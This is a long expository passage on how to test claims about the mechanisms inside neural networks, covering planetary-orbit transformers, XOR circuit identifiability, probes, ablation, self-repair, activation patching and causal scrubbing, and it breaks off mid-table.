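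Narrower claims avoid much of this problem. In 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse to measure how far its gravity bends their light. General relativity predicted 1.75 arcseconds at the sun's edge, twice the Newtonian figure. Roberts distinguishes several claims the photographs might support. To conclude that these stars appeared to shift by about the right amount, one must assume little more than that the measurement errors were random and the plates reliable. To conclude that light passing the sun bent by that amount, one must also assume that nothing else on its route, such as a dust cloud, bent it. To conclude that gravity was the cause, one must rule out effects of gas around the sun.

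Mayo accepts that at any stage scientists have severely tested only limited aspects of a theory. Critics such as the philosopher Larry Laudan object that this avoids the original question of whether the evidence supports the whole theory. The objection has less force for networks, because an analyst can test the variables of a proposed algorithm one at a time and often needs only some of them. The likelihood calculation is useful alongside severe tests because it immediately shows when a passed test could not have distinguished between two specific rival hypotheses.

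### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

The motion of planets offers a much grander pair of rivals than two ways of sorting a list. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler described the path of each planet as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A system could predict a planet's next position by fitting an ellipse to its past positions and continuing along the curve. Or it could calculate the force and use it to work out how the planet will move over the next short interval. For a single planet circling a much heavier sun, both methods give the same answer. They give different answers in other cases, because Newton's law also applies to falling apples and to planets that pull each other off their ellipses.

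In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the positions of up to ten planets at regular intervals. On systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

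The score is excellent, but this was not a severe test of whether the model has learned physics. Planets move only a little between observations, so repeating the last position already removes more than 99.8% of the squared error that comes from guessing each orbit's average position. The transformer's error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position, but a model that fits ellipses could achieve this too. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another because it is very small, so the simulated data contained nothing that Kepler's method could not predict.

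They therefore fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the model predicted the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 10,000 systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. They did this for five samples of systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

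The formulas probably mean only that no simple law fits the predictions, not that the network stores a law with a double cosine in it. The comparison with an "oracle" is more informative. The oracle was a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities to predict forces from the most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so a learner that worked from the right quantities could have passed.

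The oracle had an advantage. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a model given only positions can hardly work out the mass, although the force depends on it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by adding to the training data the force at two moments from each test system. In the experiment on our solar system, they also rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses and leaves only direction and distance. The model still did poorly, as did a separate model trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which are easier to infer from the motion.

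All of this evidence is behavioural. Vafa and colleagues chose this approach partly because reading a network's internal states may not show which of them it relies on. Testing how a model learns a new task could distinguish a Newtonian model from one that fits curves, which testing it on new orbits could not do. This supports Williams and colleagues' point about behavioural signatures. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that testing for good prediction is a solved problem, but testing for understanding needed a new method.

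The failure is stronger evidence against Newton's law as the model's mechanism than for any particular alternative. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had "piecemeal heuristics", but a model that fitted ellipses might also have got the forces wrong. Their behavioural tests with the board game Othello did give positive evidence for a specific alternative. Several kinds of network learned to name a legal next move more than 99% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned the networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the true board. Further tests showed that the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

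### Forces in one network, ellipses in another

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed the failure of Vafa's model to learn Newton's law partly to how it represented space. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated random code for each, so it had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the published weights with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers fitted to match a chosen quantity as closely as possible. The best probe for position had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Newton's law depends on distance, so a model that can't measure distances accurately will have trouble with it.

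They then trained new transformers on a simpler problem, with one planet, a fixed sun of constant mass and continuous coordinates. During training they added small errors to the past positions, to make the model more robust to its own errors when predicting many steps ahead. They also varied the context, which is the number of past positions given to the model. Under Newton's law, two positions, the present one and the one before it, are enough to determine the next. The table shows the R² of the best linear probes.

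| Context | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 steps | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context produces a Newtonian model and a long context produces a Keplerian one, which fits an ellipse to past positions. If they are right, someone looking for Newton's law would pick the wrong network by choosing the one with the better behavioural score. The Keplerian network predicts better because it uses many past positions, which makes it less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

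But does an R² of 0.999 show that the two-step network computes with forces? A probe can find a quantity in a network that makes no use of it, and force is unusually easy to come by in this problem. Over a short interval Δt, a planet moves approximately according to:

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Because acceleration is force divided by mass, a network that holds the last two positions and accurately predicts the next one also holds, by subtraction, something close to the force in each direction. This would be true even if the network made its prediction by fitting an ellipse. Liu and colleagues also searched many places in the network and reported the best R² for each quantity. That is a reasonable way to find a representation, but it makes a high score less surprising.

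The comparison between the two networks is still evidence. The 100-step network predicted more accurately, yet its best force probes reached only about 0.9, so accurate prediction does not automatically make force easy to read. But the two-step network has only two positions to work with, and is more likely to keep both in a form that a probe can easily read. The ellipse result seems somewhat stronger to me than the force result would be by itself, because an orbit's length and width are not simple differences between neighbouring positions, and a network is less likely to contain them unless they help it predict.

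 Liu and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes detect only implicit knowledge, and only of quantities that the researcher already thought to look for.

A further behavioural test could help show how the 100-step network works. The simulation could give the planet a sudden push halfway through an orbit. A network that calculates forces from the latest positions should soon follow the new orbit, whereas one that fits an ellipse to the whole history should predict poorly for some time because that history still includes positions from the old orbit. The push would not reveal the two-step network's method, because two steps later its input contains only positions from the new orbit. To find out whether that network uses the force, researchers would have to change the force represented inside it and check whether the predicted position moves as Newton's law implies.

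## Finding the rival mechanisms that fit the same behaviour

A likelihood ratio can compare only hypotheses that someone has thought of, so an analyst should list the rival mechanisms before claiming that a network uses one of them. A complete list isn't feasible for most tasks, but researchers have come close for a few very simple ones, and those lists were long.

One such task is exclusive-or (XOR), which takes two inputs and is true when exactly one of them is true. Two formulas for it are:

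- the not-both formula: (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- the either-alone formula: (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

With 1 for true and 0 for false, they work as follows.

| A | B | Not-both: A OR B | Not-both: A AND B | Either-alone: A AND NOT B | Either-alone: B AND NOT A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

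A tester can try all four inputs and still be unable to choose, because the formulas differ only in their intermediate values.

To list rival mechanisms for a larger task, the analyst first specifies the behaviour and the range of inputs, then writes down every algorithm they can find that would produce that behaviour. They then work out which intermediate values each algorithm needs and look for a test that would tell the algorithms apart.

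The list should also include the possibility that the method would have found an "explanation" in anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which standard analyses of a brain scan found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. In one demonstration, linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of the language model BERT far better than chance, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on the same layer of 100 randomised copies.

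### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

A claim is identifiable if the evidence and stated assumptions leave only one possible answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards for mechanistic explanations make those explanations identifiable. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons (units with one activation each) and one output, and it computes XOR perfectly.

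Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and kept those that got every answer right. For each neuron in these circuits, they looked for logic gates (simple operations such as AND) that matched its activations, counting activations above some threshold as 1 and the rest as 0. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each.

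The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The test uses interchange interventions, in which the analyst patches a neuron with its activation from another input and makes the matching change in the formula. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these interventions after which the network and the formula give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate formulas, and both had mappings between formula and network with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such mappings in total, leaving out any that a broader mapping contained.

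As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect minimal mapping.

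Méloux and colleagues expected that training one network on more tasks would leave it less spare capacity for alternative explanations. They trained networks with hidden layers of three neurons to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, then did not change significantly.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, searched its last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these. The problem therefore persisted with realistic data. The result is weaker evidence about scale, because the part they searched was barely bigger than the XOR network.

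### How many of these explanations conflict

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition is broad, and some pairs that meet it hardly differ.

One circuit in an XOR network has 24 possible interpretations. In two of these, one neuron computes A AND B and another computes A XOR B. The output neuron copies the XOR neuron in one interpretation, while in the other it checks that the XOR neuron is 1 and the AND neuron is 0. These two gates would give different results only if both neurons were 1, which no input can cause. Across all 24 interpretations, there are only six different patterns of 0s and 1s in the neurons, and each pattern appears four times under different gate names.

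Some of the remaining differences come from the choice of threshold. One neuron in the first layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. It computes NOT (A AND B) if the threshold is low and NOT (A OR B) if it is high. Both descriptions are fair but crude, since the neuron in effect counts how many inputs are on. The tens of thousands of explanations in the main example therefore probably include far fewer real rivals, though even six is too many to justify speaking of "the" mechanism.

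Explanations that name different locations don't always conflict either. In the same network, the not-both formula fits equally well with A OR B assigned to either of two first-layer neurons. It can be true of both neurons that overwriting them changes the answer as the formula predicts. At most one can be the only place where the network represents A OR B, and here neither is, because overwriting either neuron affects the output.

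Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as the same if every network that implements one also implements the other, a criterion that doesn't depend on location. They tested it on the task of checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. They then measured how hard it was to tell the algorithms apart from the networks' internal representations, on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. The average was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. This was a favourable case, since they had built the networks and knew which algorithm each one used.

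### Rivals in language models

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained on toy tasks differ drastically from large language models, and that the problem may not carry over. But they think anyone who expects it to disappear at larger scales should show why. Nobody can enumerate all the circuits in a language model, so the evidence in these models comes from finding particular alternatives.

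Rival mechanisms for the same behaviour are not rare. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports circuits in the same language model that barely overlap but can each perform the same task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes separate groups of neurons that can each change a model's answer. Researchers have also published competing accounts of how networks learn modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

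But two circuits with different parts may do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) exam, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task where the model should predict D after seeing A B C D and later A B C. The researchers varied how common the copied words were in the training data, repeated each circuit search three times, and found 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, which looked like specialisation, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of their performance.

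To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In these models, the circuits differed in both their parts and what they did. The method did not compare individual word positions or features within a component, so it could have missed smaller differences between the Pythia circuits.

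*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found the opposite in other tasks, where circuits that explained a model's behaviour on one variant of a task often failed on another. An analyst who finds two circuits should therefore test each on the other's inputs before deciding whether they are rivals.

### Whether the explanation has to be unique

On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what a network will do and lets people control it, even if other explanations work equally well. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions, though they seem to describe different underlying entities.

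Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that success on one set of tests is evidence about new cases only if it rules out explanations that would pass those tests but fail later. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and probes that failed on new kinds of input. In their view, knowing that a method works may be enough for exploration, but before a safety-critical system goes into use, people also need to know why the method works and when it will stop working.

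XOR can illustrate both positions. Suppose one network implements the not-both formula by adding its inputs. One neuron fires if A + B is above 0.5, a second fires if A + B is above 1.5, and the output is 1 if only the first fires. Another network implements the either-alone formula by subtracting them. One neuron fires if A − B is above 0.5, a second fires if B − A is above 0.5, and the output is 1 if either fires.

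The two networks always agree as long as the inputs are 0 or 1 and nobody changes the networks. But if a faulty sensor sends 0.5 to both inputs, the adding network outputs 1 and the subtracting network outputs 0. Damage also affects them differently. If the neuron with the 1.5 threshold stops firing, the adding network wrongly answers 1 when both inputs are 1. If the subtracting network loses one of its neurons, it still gets that case right, but wrongly answers 0 when one particular input is on alone.

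When two circuits from a language model are compared, the one that scores better on one set of prompts can also do worse on new ones. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits that the same search method had found for the same task. They scored each circuit by how closely its probabilities matched the full model's on one set of prompts, then counted how often it gave the full model's answer on another set. In 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the better score gave the model's answer less often on the new prompts. The change of prompts may not be the only reason, since matching probabilities and matching answers are different measures.

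*Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (McCormick, 2026) resolves much of this dispute by defining a question as identified if every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. Passing all four XOR tests identifies the output for the inputs 1 and 1, but not for 0.5 and 0.5. If two compatible mechanisms give different answers, no method using only that evidence can guarantee being right more than half the time.

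By this standard, the pragmatists are right that an explanation needn't be unique, because rivals that agree on the question at hand are interchangeable. But an analyst has to check that they agree, as Joshi and colleagues argue, and can't infer it from past success. Like the pragmatists, Joshi and colleagues accept that different uses require different levels of precision. They suggest that editing a single piece of knowledge requires a more exact account of a model's internals than steering its behaviour does. An analyst also has to rule out more rivals when a claim covers more new situations.

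### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

When several explanations fit, people often choose the simplest. For XOR, which formula is simpler depends on how they count operations. If AND, OR and NOT each count as one, the not-both formula uses four and the either-alone formula uses five, so not-both is simpler. But a network can implement NOT with a negative weight, without a separate operation. If "AND NOT" counts as a single operation, both formulas use three.

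Preferring the simplest circuit can also rule out the right one, as a small example in *Dead Salmons* shows. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy it, and the output is A OR B. Removing either neuron leaves a circuit that still gives the right output for both inputs, so A alone, B alone, and both together all fit the behaviour. A preference for the smallest circuit rules out the pair, but it can't decide between A alone and B alone because they have the same structure.

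Now suppose the analyst sets A to 1 while X is 0. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes the circuit with A alone in the same way. Only the circuit with both A and B predicts both results, and the preference for simplicity had eliminated it.

In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, preferring sparse circuits did not single out one explanation either. They ask whether it is reasonable to dismiss a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. McCormick proposes treating simplicity like any other assumption. Analysts who rely on it should state how they measured it, which alternatives would remain without it, and what result would show that they chose wrongly.

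### Assumptions that narrow the field

McCormick uses "identifying structure" to mean what makes a question about mechanisms answerable: limits on which mechanisms are possible, limits on how a mechanism produces what people measure, and data varied enough to separate the remaining candidates. The paper is about using machine learning to study the outside world, where the causes are usually hidden, but identifying mechanisms inside a network requires the same three things.

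McCormick's main example is Gregor Mendel's work on peas. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants with each other, the offspring were round and yellow, round and green, wrinkled and yellow, or wrinkled and green in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. He explained this by hereditary factors that each parent passes on. Someone who saw only the totals could suppose instead that every pea has a three-quarters chance of being round and an independent three-quarters chance of being yellow, regardless of its parents, which gives the same ratio. But for a cross between a hybrid and a wrinkled green plant, Mendel's rule predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, whereas the rival still predicts 9:3:3:1.

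McCormick simulated these crosses and trained 60 small neural networks only on the offspring of hybrid parents. Another 60 also trained on other crosses, with each type labelled. McCormick then asked both groups to predict the offspring of a round yellow and a wrinkled green parent. Among the best-performing networks in each group, the average disagreement was 0.095 without the extra crosses and 0.029 with them, where 0 means that all the networks made the same prediction. The comparison favours the second group a little, because only that group had trained on crosses of this kind.

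For the XOR network, an analyst could limit the mechanisms to formulas with at most three layers of AND, OR and NOT. Méloux and colleagues did this in their wider experiments, which left 56 formulas for XOR. Only four of these had perfect mappings in the network with the 24 interpretations discussed above. The analyst could also fix each neuron's threshold before the search and then test inputs between 0 and 1.

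Such limits help only if they are true. A rule that every neuron stands for a single 0 or 1 would remove the ambiguity about the neuron that counts its inputs, but it would also rule out describing that neuron as a counter, which seems to be the best description available.

Readers can judge these assumptions only if analysts state them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section devoted to its assumptions. McCormick proposes attaching a "mechanism card" to every claimed mechanism, listing the assumptions, what they establish, and at least one test that could prove the claim wrong. If several mechanisms survive, the analyst should report them all and state which conclusions they share. McCormick agrees that science often proceeds on partial evidence, and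 asks only that people label it as such. For the XOR network, an analyst might report that it gives the right answer on all four inputs, that at least six patterns of intermediate values fit one of its circuits, and that nobody has tried inputs between 0 and 1.

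## Testing a mechanism by intervening inside the network

An analyst with access to a network can look for the intermediate values that distinguish rival mechanisms, and change them. The kind of test determines which conclusions its result can support. Joshi and colleagues sort these conclusions using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which has three rungs. An associational claim is that two things go together. An interventional claim is that changing one changes the other. A counterfactual claim is that, in one particular case, changing one would have changed the other. Evidence for a claim on one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next.

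One example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If the activations in some layer predict whether it will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may play no part in producing it. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal on the tested prompts. This doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change would stop a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). For a single prompt that did get a harmful answer, the counterfactual question is what change would have made the model refuse. This is easier to answer for a network than for a patient or an economy, because the analyst can rerun the same prompt with only that change. But the answer applies only to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires a model of how the network's parts depend on one another.

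In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. A typical case was a patching result described with the verb "encodes". They attribute the problem to unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings. The count depends on their judgement of what each verb implies.

The hierarchy does not separate two interventional claims, that a part matters and that it does a particular job. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make this distinction one of five principles drawn largely from the history of neuroscience. The other four are that an analyst should treat the choice of what to study (a neuron, a head, a population of neurons) as a hypothesis, distinguish information that is present from information the network uses, work out how the parts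 depend on one another, and check what stays the same across training runs and other conditions. All five rest on a "Principle 0", that any result depends partly on how the researcher measured it.

| Test | Control | What it can show | Usual false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing: predict a quantity from activations | The same probe on a randomised network | The information is present | The network uses it |
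| Ablation: remove a part's contribution | Removing similar parts chosen at random | The part matters | The part holds the content of the answer |
| Patching with matched content | Patching from inputs with other content | What the part carries | Only this part carries it |
| Predicting downstream quantities | Quantities that should stay the same | What the part does | The whole mechanism is known |

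### Probes

The analyst should score a probe on inputs that weren't used to fit it. The analyst should also run the probe on a randomised network, where it may do about as well, as it did with BERT and the film reviews.

Even if a probe beats this control, the network may not use what the probe found, as with the planetary networks. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. Language models also encode linguistic properties that their training task did not require.

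A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. Researchers could still decode task features from the prefrontal cortex after leaving out the neurons that individually responded to them, so a search for single neurons could have missed how the brain stored those features. Joshi and colleagues add that a concept may take up several dimensions of a network's activations. Probes trained on different data may then find different directions, each partly right.

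Reading activations may also add little to what an observer could learn from behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and asked them to predict how edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. These agents did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This is evidence against the tools as the agents used them, but the activations may still contain useful information that the tools missed.

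### Ablation

An analyst can show that part of a network matters by ablating it, which means setting its contribution to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input, and measuring the change in performance. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small, sets three conditions for treating a drop in performance as evidence about one attention head. The analyst must check that the code removes what it is supposed to remove. The performance measure must be above its minimum before the ablation, so that damage can lower it. The drop must also be larger than the drop from ablating comparable heads, on data that was not used to choose the head.

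Another useful control is to ablate something that failed an earlier test. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looks for a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of activations) that governs whether a model gives way in a conversation. The researchers also ablated a direction that had failed validation. If that had changed the model's behaviour, the ablation would have been disturbing the model in some general way.

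Yavuz shows that a group of neurons can pass such controls without carrying anything specific to the question. The small language model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected 12 neurons with large effects and measured the answer margin, the model's score for the right option minus its score for the wrong one. Zeroing the 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to the group's effect. The group also mattered for rephrased questions, and zeroing it cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

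Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values on other capital questions, and the margin changed by about 1% or less. The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question. A typical activation had a size of about 2.5 and differed from its average on the other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing the neurons removed a steady signal that the answer depends on, but this doesn't show where the network stores the capitals. The neurons may still carry something that all the questions share, such as the two-option format, because swapping values among such questions would leave it in place.

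The choice of replacement therefore changes what an ablation tests. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that the choice of measure and reference inputs can also change the result.

### Self-repair

Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant, because other parts of the network may compensate for its loss, which is called self-repair. When GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and backup heads do more of this copying if researchers remove the main ones. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), one backup head added 0.07 to the right name's lead in the intact model and 0.21 after the researchers removed the main heads. The contribution of a randomly chosen head stayed near zero.

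Some heads compensate by doing less. McDougall and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied two heads that push down the score of whatever name the model is about to predict. Without the name movers, these heads have less to push down, and their weaker push accounts for 39% of the self-repair in this task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair on ordinary text. When they ablated the heads of Pythia-1B across a million tokens (words or pieces of words), the rest of the model partly made up for the loss of many heads in later layers.

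A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a head does little. The analyst can also ablate the suspected backups, or measure how much the head itself adds to the output before anything else reacts. An intervention can also exaggerate a component's importance, as Hu and colleagues describe in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a finch from singing properly, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The region seems more essential to singing than it is because suddenly silencing it also disrupts circuits further along.

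Does a backup switch on when the main part fails, or was it responding to the main part all along? A single ablation can't tell, because it compares only two states of the network. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the damage by degrees. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two "core" neurons that carried just over half of the models' preference for the right verdict. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. The researchers moved the core neurons from their normal value towards their value on the partner, by a dose λ. At λ = 1 nothing changes, at λ = 0 the neurons are halfway, and at λ = −1 they have the partner's value. The contribution E<sub>r</sub> of a later unit r to the right verdict was close to a straight line:

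E<sub>r</sub>(λ) = own<sub>r</sub> + γ<sub>r</sub>λ

own<sub>r</sub> is what the unit contributes regardless of the core's signal, and γ<sub>r</sub> is how strongly it responds to that signal. Suppose own<sub>r</sub> is 1 and γ<sub>r</sub> is −3. In the undamaged model the unit contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which counts against the right verdict. When λ falls to 0, it contributes 1. The unit follows the same rule in both cases, although someone who saw only these two numbers might conclude that it had changed its behaviour to compensate for the damage.

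Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, as in the example. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at the doses halfway between them, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law. This is good evidence that much apparent repair is an opposing effect that is present even without the intervention. The evidence does not cover the other three heads. The proportions may also differ among other units, because the researchers chose these 81 for weights that visibly favoured or suppressed words for true and false.

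### Patching with matched content

The analyst tests what information a part carries by replacing its activity with its activity on another input, whose content is known, and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Yavuz's other study does this with two-step riddles. It follows a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", then with "Simba" after researchers removed 18 neurons.

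Yavuz asked three smaller models riddles such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step, or bridge, is Simba. For each riddle, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their values from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Qwen3-1.7B then favoured the bridge over the right answer in 10 of 11 riddles, Llama-3.2-1B in 10 of 11 and Gemma-3-1B in 8 of 10. Patching random neurons never had this effect.

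Yavuz ran two more experiments to test whether the content mattered. When the same neurons were patched with values from a different riddle, the margin still fell by a median of 85 to 92%, so much of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer and doesn't require the matching bridge. But when Yavuz patched the neurons chosen for one riddle while the model answered a second, using the second riddle's own first-step question as the source, the margin fell by only 9 to 18%. On their own riddles, the same neurons had cut it by more than 150%, enough to reverse the preference. Unlike the neurons in the capital-city study, these are tied to particular content, although Yavuz does not claim that they encode only the bridge.

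They are also not the only neurons that could reverse the preference. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested them all. In the *Lion King* riddle, the smallest subset that reversed the preference had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In some of the riddles that the full group had flipped, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the preference. This was true of 3 of 10 riddles for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. Across the three models, it happened in 13 of the 15 riddles where the original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. Still, it makes sense that many different small changes would be enough when a model is already close to changing its answer.

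Joshi and colleagues describe the corresponding error as inferring necessity from sufficiency. Patching can show that a set of neurons is sufficient to change the answer, but not that the model needs those neurons to produce the behaviour. They recommend putting activations from another run into a normal run to see whether the behaviour breaks, and restoring normal activations in a disrupted run to see whether it returns. Redundancy can still mislead the analyst. In the network from the previous section, neurons A and B both copy the input and the output is A OR B, so either neuron is sufficient and neither is necessary.

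### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) extends resampling from single parts of a network to a whole explanation. The analyst draws the explanation as a diagram of steps and states which part of the network carries out each one. If the explanation is right, the network should perform just as well when an irrelevant part's activation is replaced with its activation on any other input. The activation of a part that carries out a step can also be replaced, but only with its activation on an input where that step has the same result.

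Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the proposed explanation is that part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, part C is irrelevant, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), A's check succeeds both times, so A's activation on one input can be replaced with its activation on the other. B's check succeeds for 6 but fails for 0, so the same swap isn't allowed for B. C's activation can come from any input. Working back from the output, the method makes all the permitted replacements together and repeats this for many random samples. If the explanation is right, the network's average performance should hardly change.

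When researchers say that part of a network doesn't matter, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network never uses it. Redwood Research therefore prefers resampling a part's activations to replacing them with zeros or averages. For example, the claim that Yavuz's capital-city neurons carry no information about the particular city passes a resampling test, but zeroing the neurons would lead a researcher to wrongly reject it.

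Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't eliminate every wrong explanation, because it checks only whether each part of the network groups inputs as the explanation implies. Suppose the explanation is that part A's activation is high when the first number is greater than 3 and low otherwise. If the reverse were true, the groups would be the same and the explanation would still pass.

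This standard is still hard to meet. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that its circuits are not fully faithful by it, and that even part of the procedure was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, which the researchers used instead. They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing a network into unnatural states should harm its performance much more often than it helps. This is plausible when activations are replaced with their averages, but less so when an optimiser has searched for the intervention that produces the desired answer.

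### The dispute over dormant pathways

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which direction in a layer's activations to patch so that the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the learned patch can succeed through a pathway that the network never uses.

They illustrated this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, since it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along an equal mix of the first two units, raises both units by the same amount until they sum to 5, as they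 do in the run with input 5. The hidden units change from 1, 0, 1 to 3, 2, 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, but the change went through the dormant unit.

To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of a learned direction that cannot affect the output, then patched along the rest. They applied this test to GPT-2 small's name task and measured how much the right name's lead over the wrong one fell.

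| What they patched | Fall in the lead | After removing the disconnected part |
|---|---|---|
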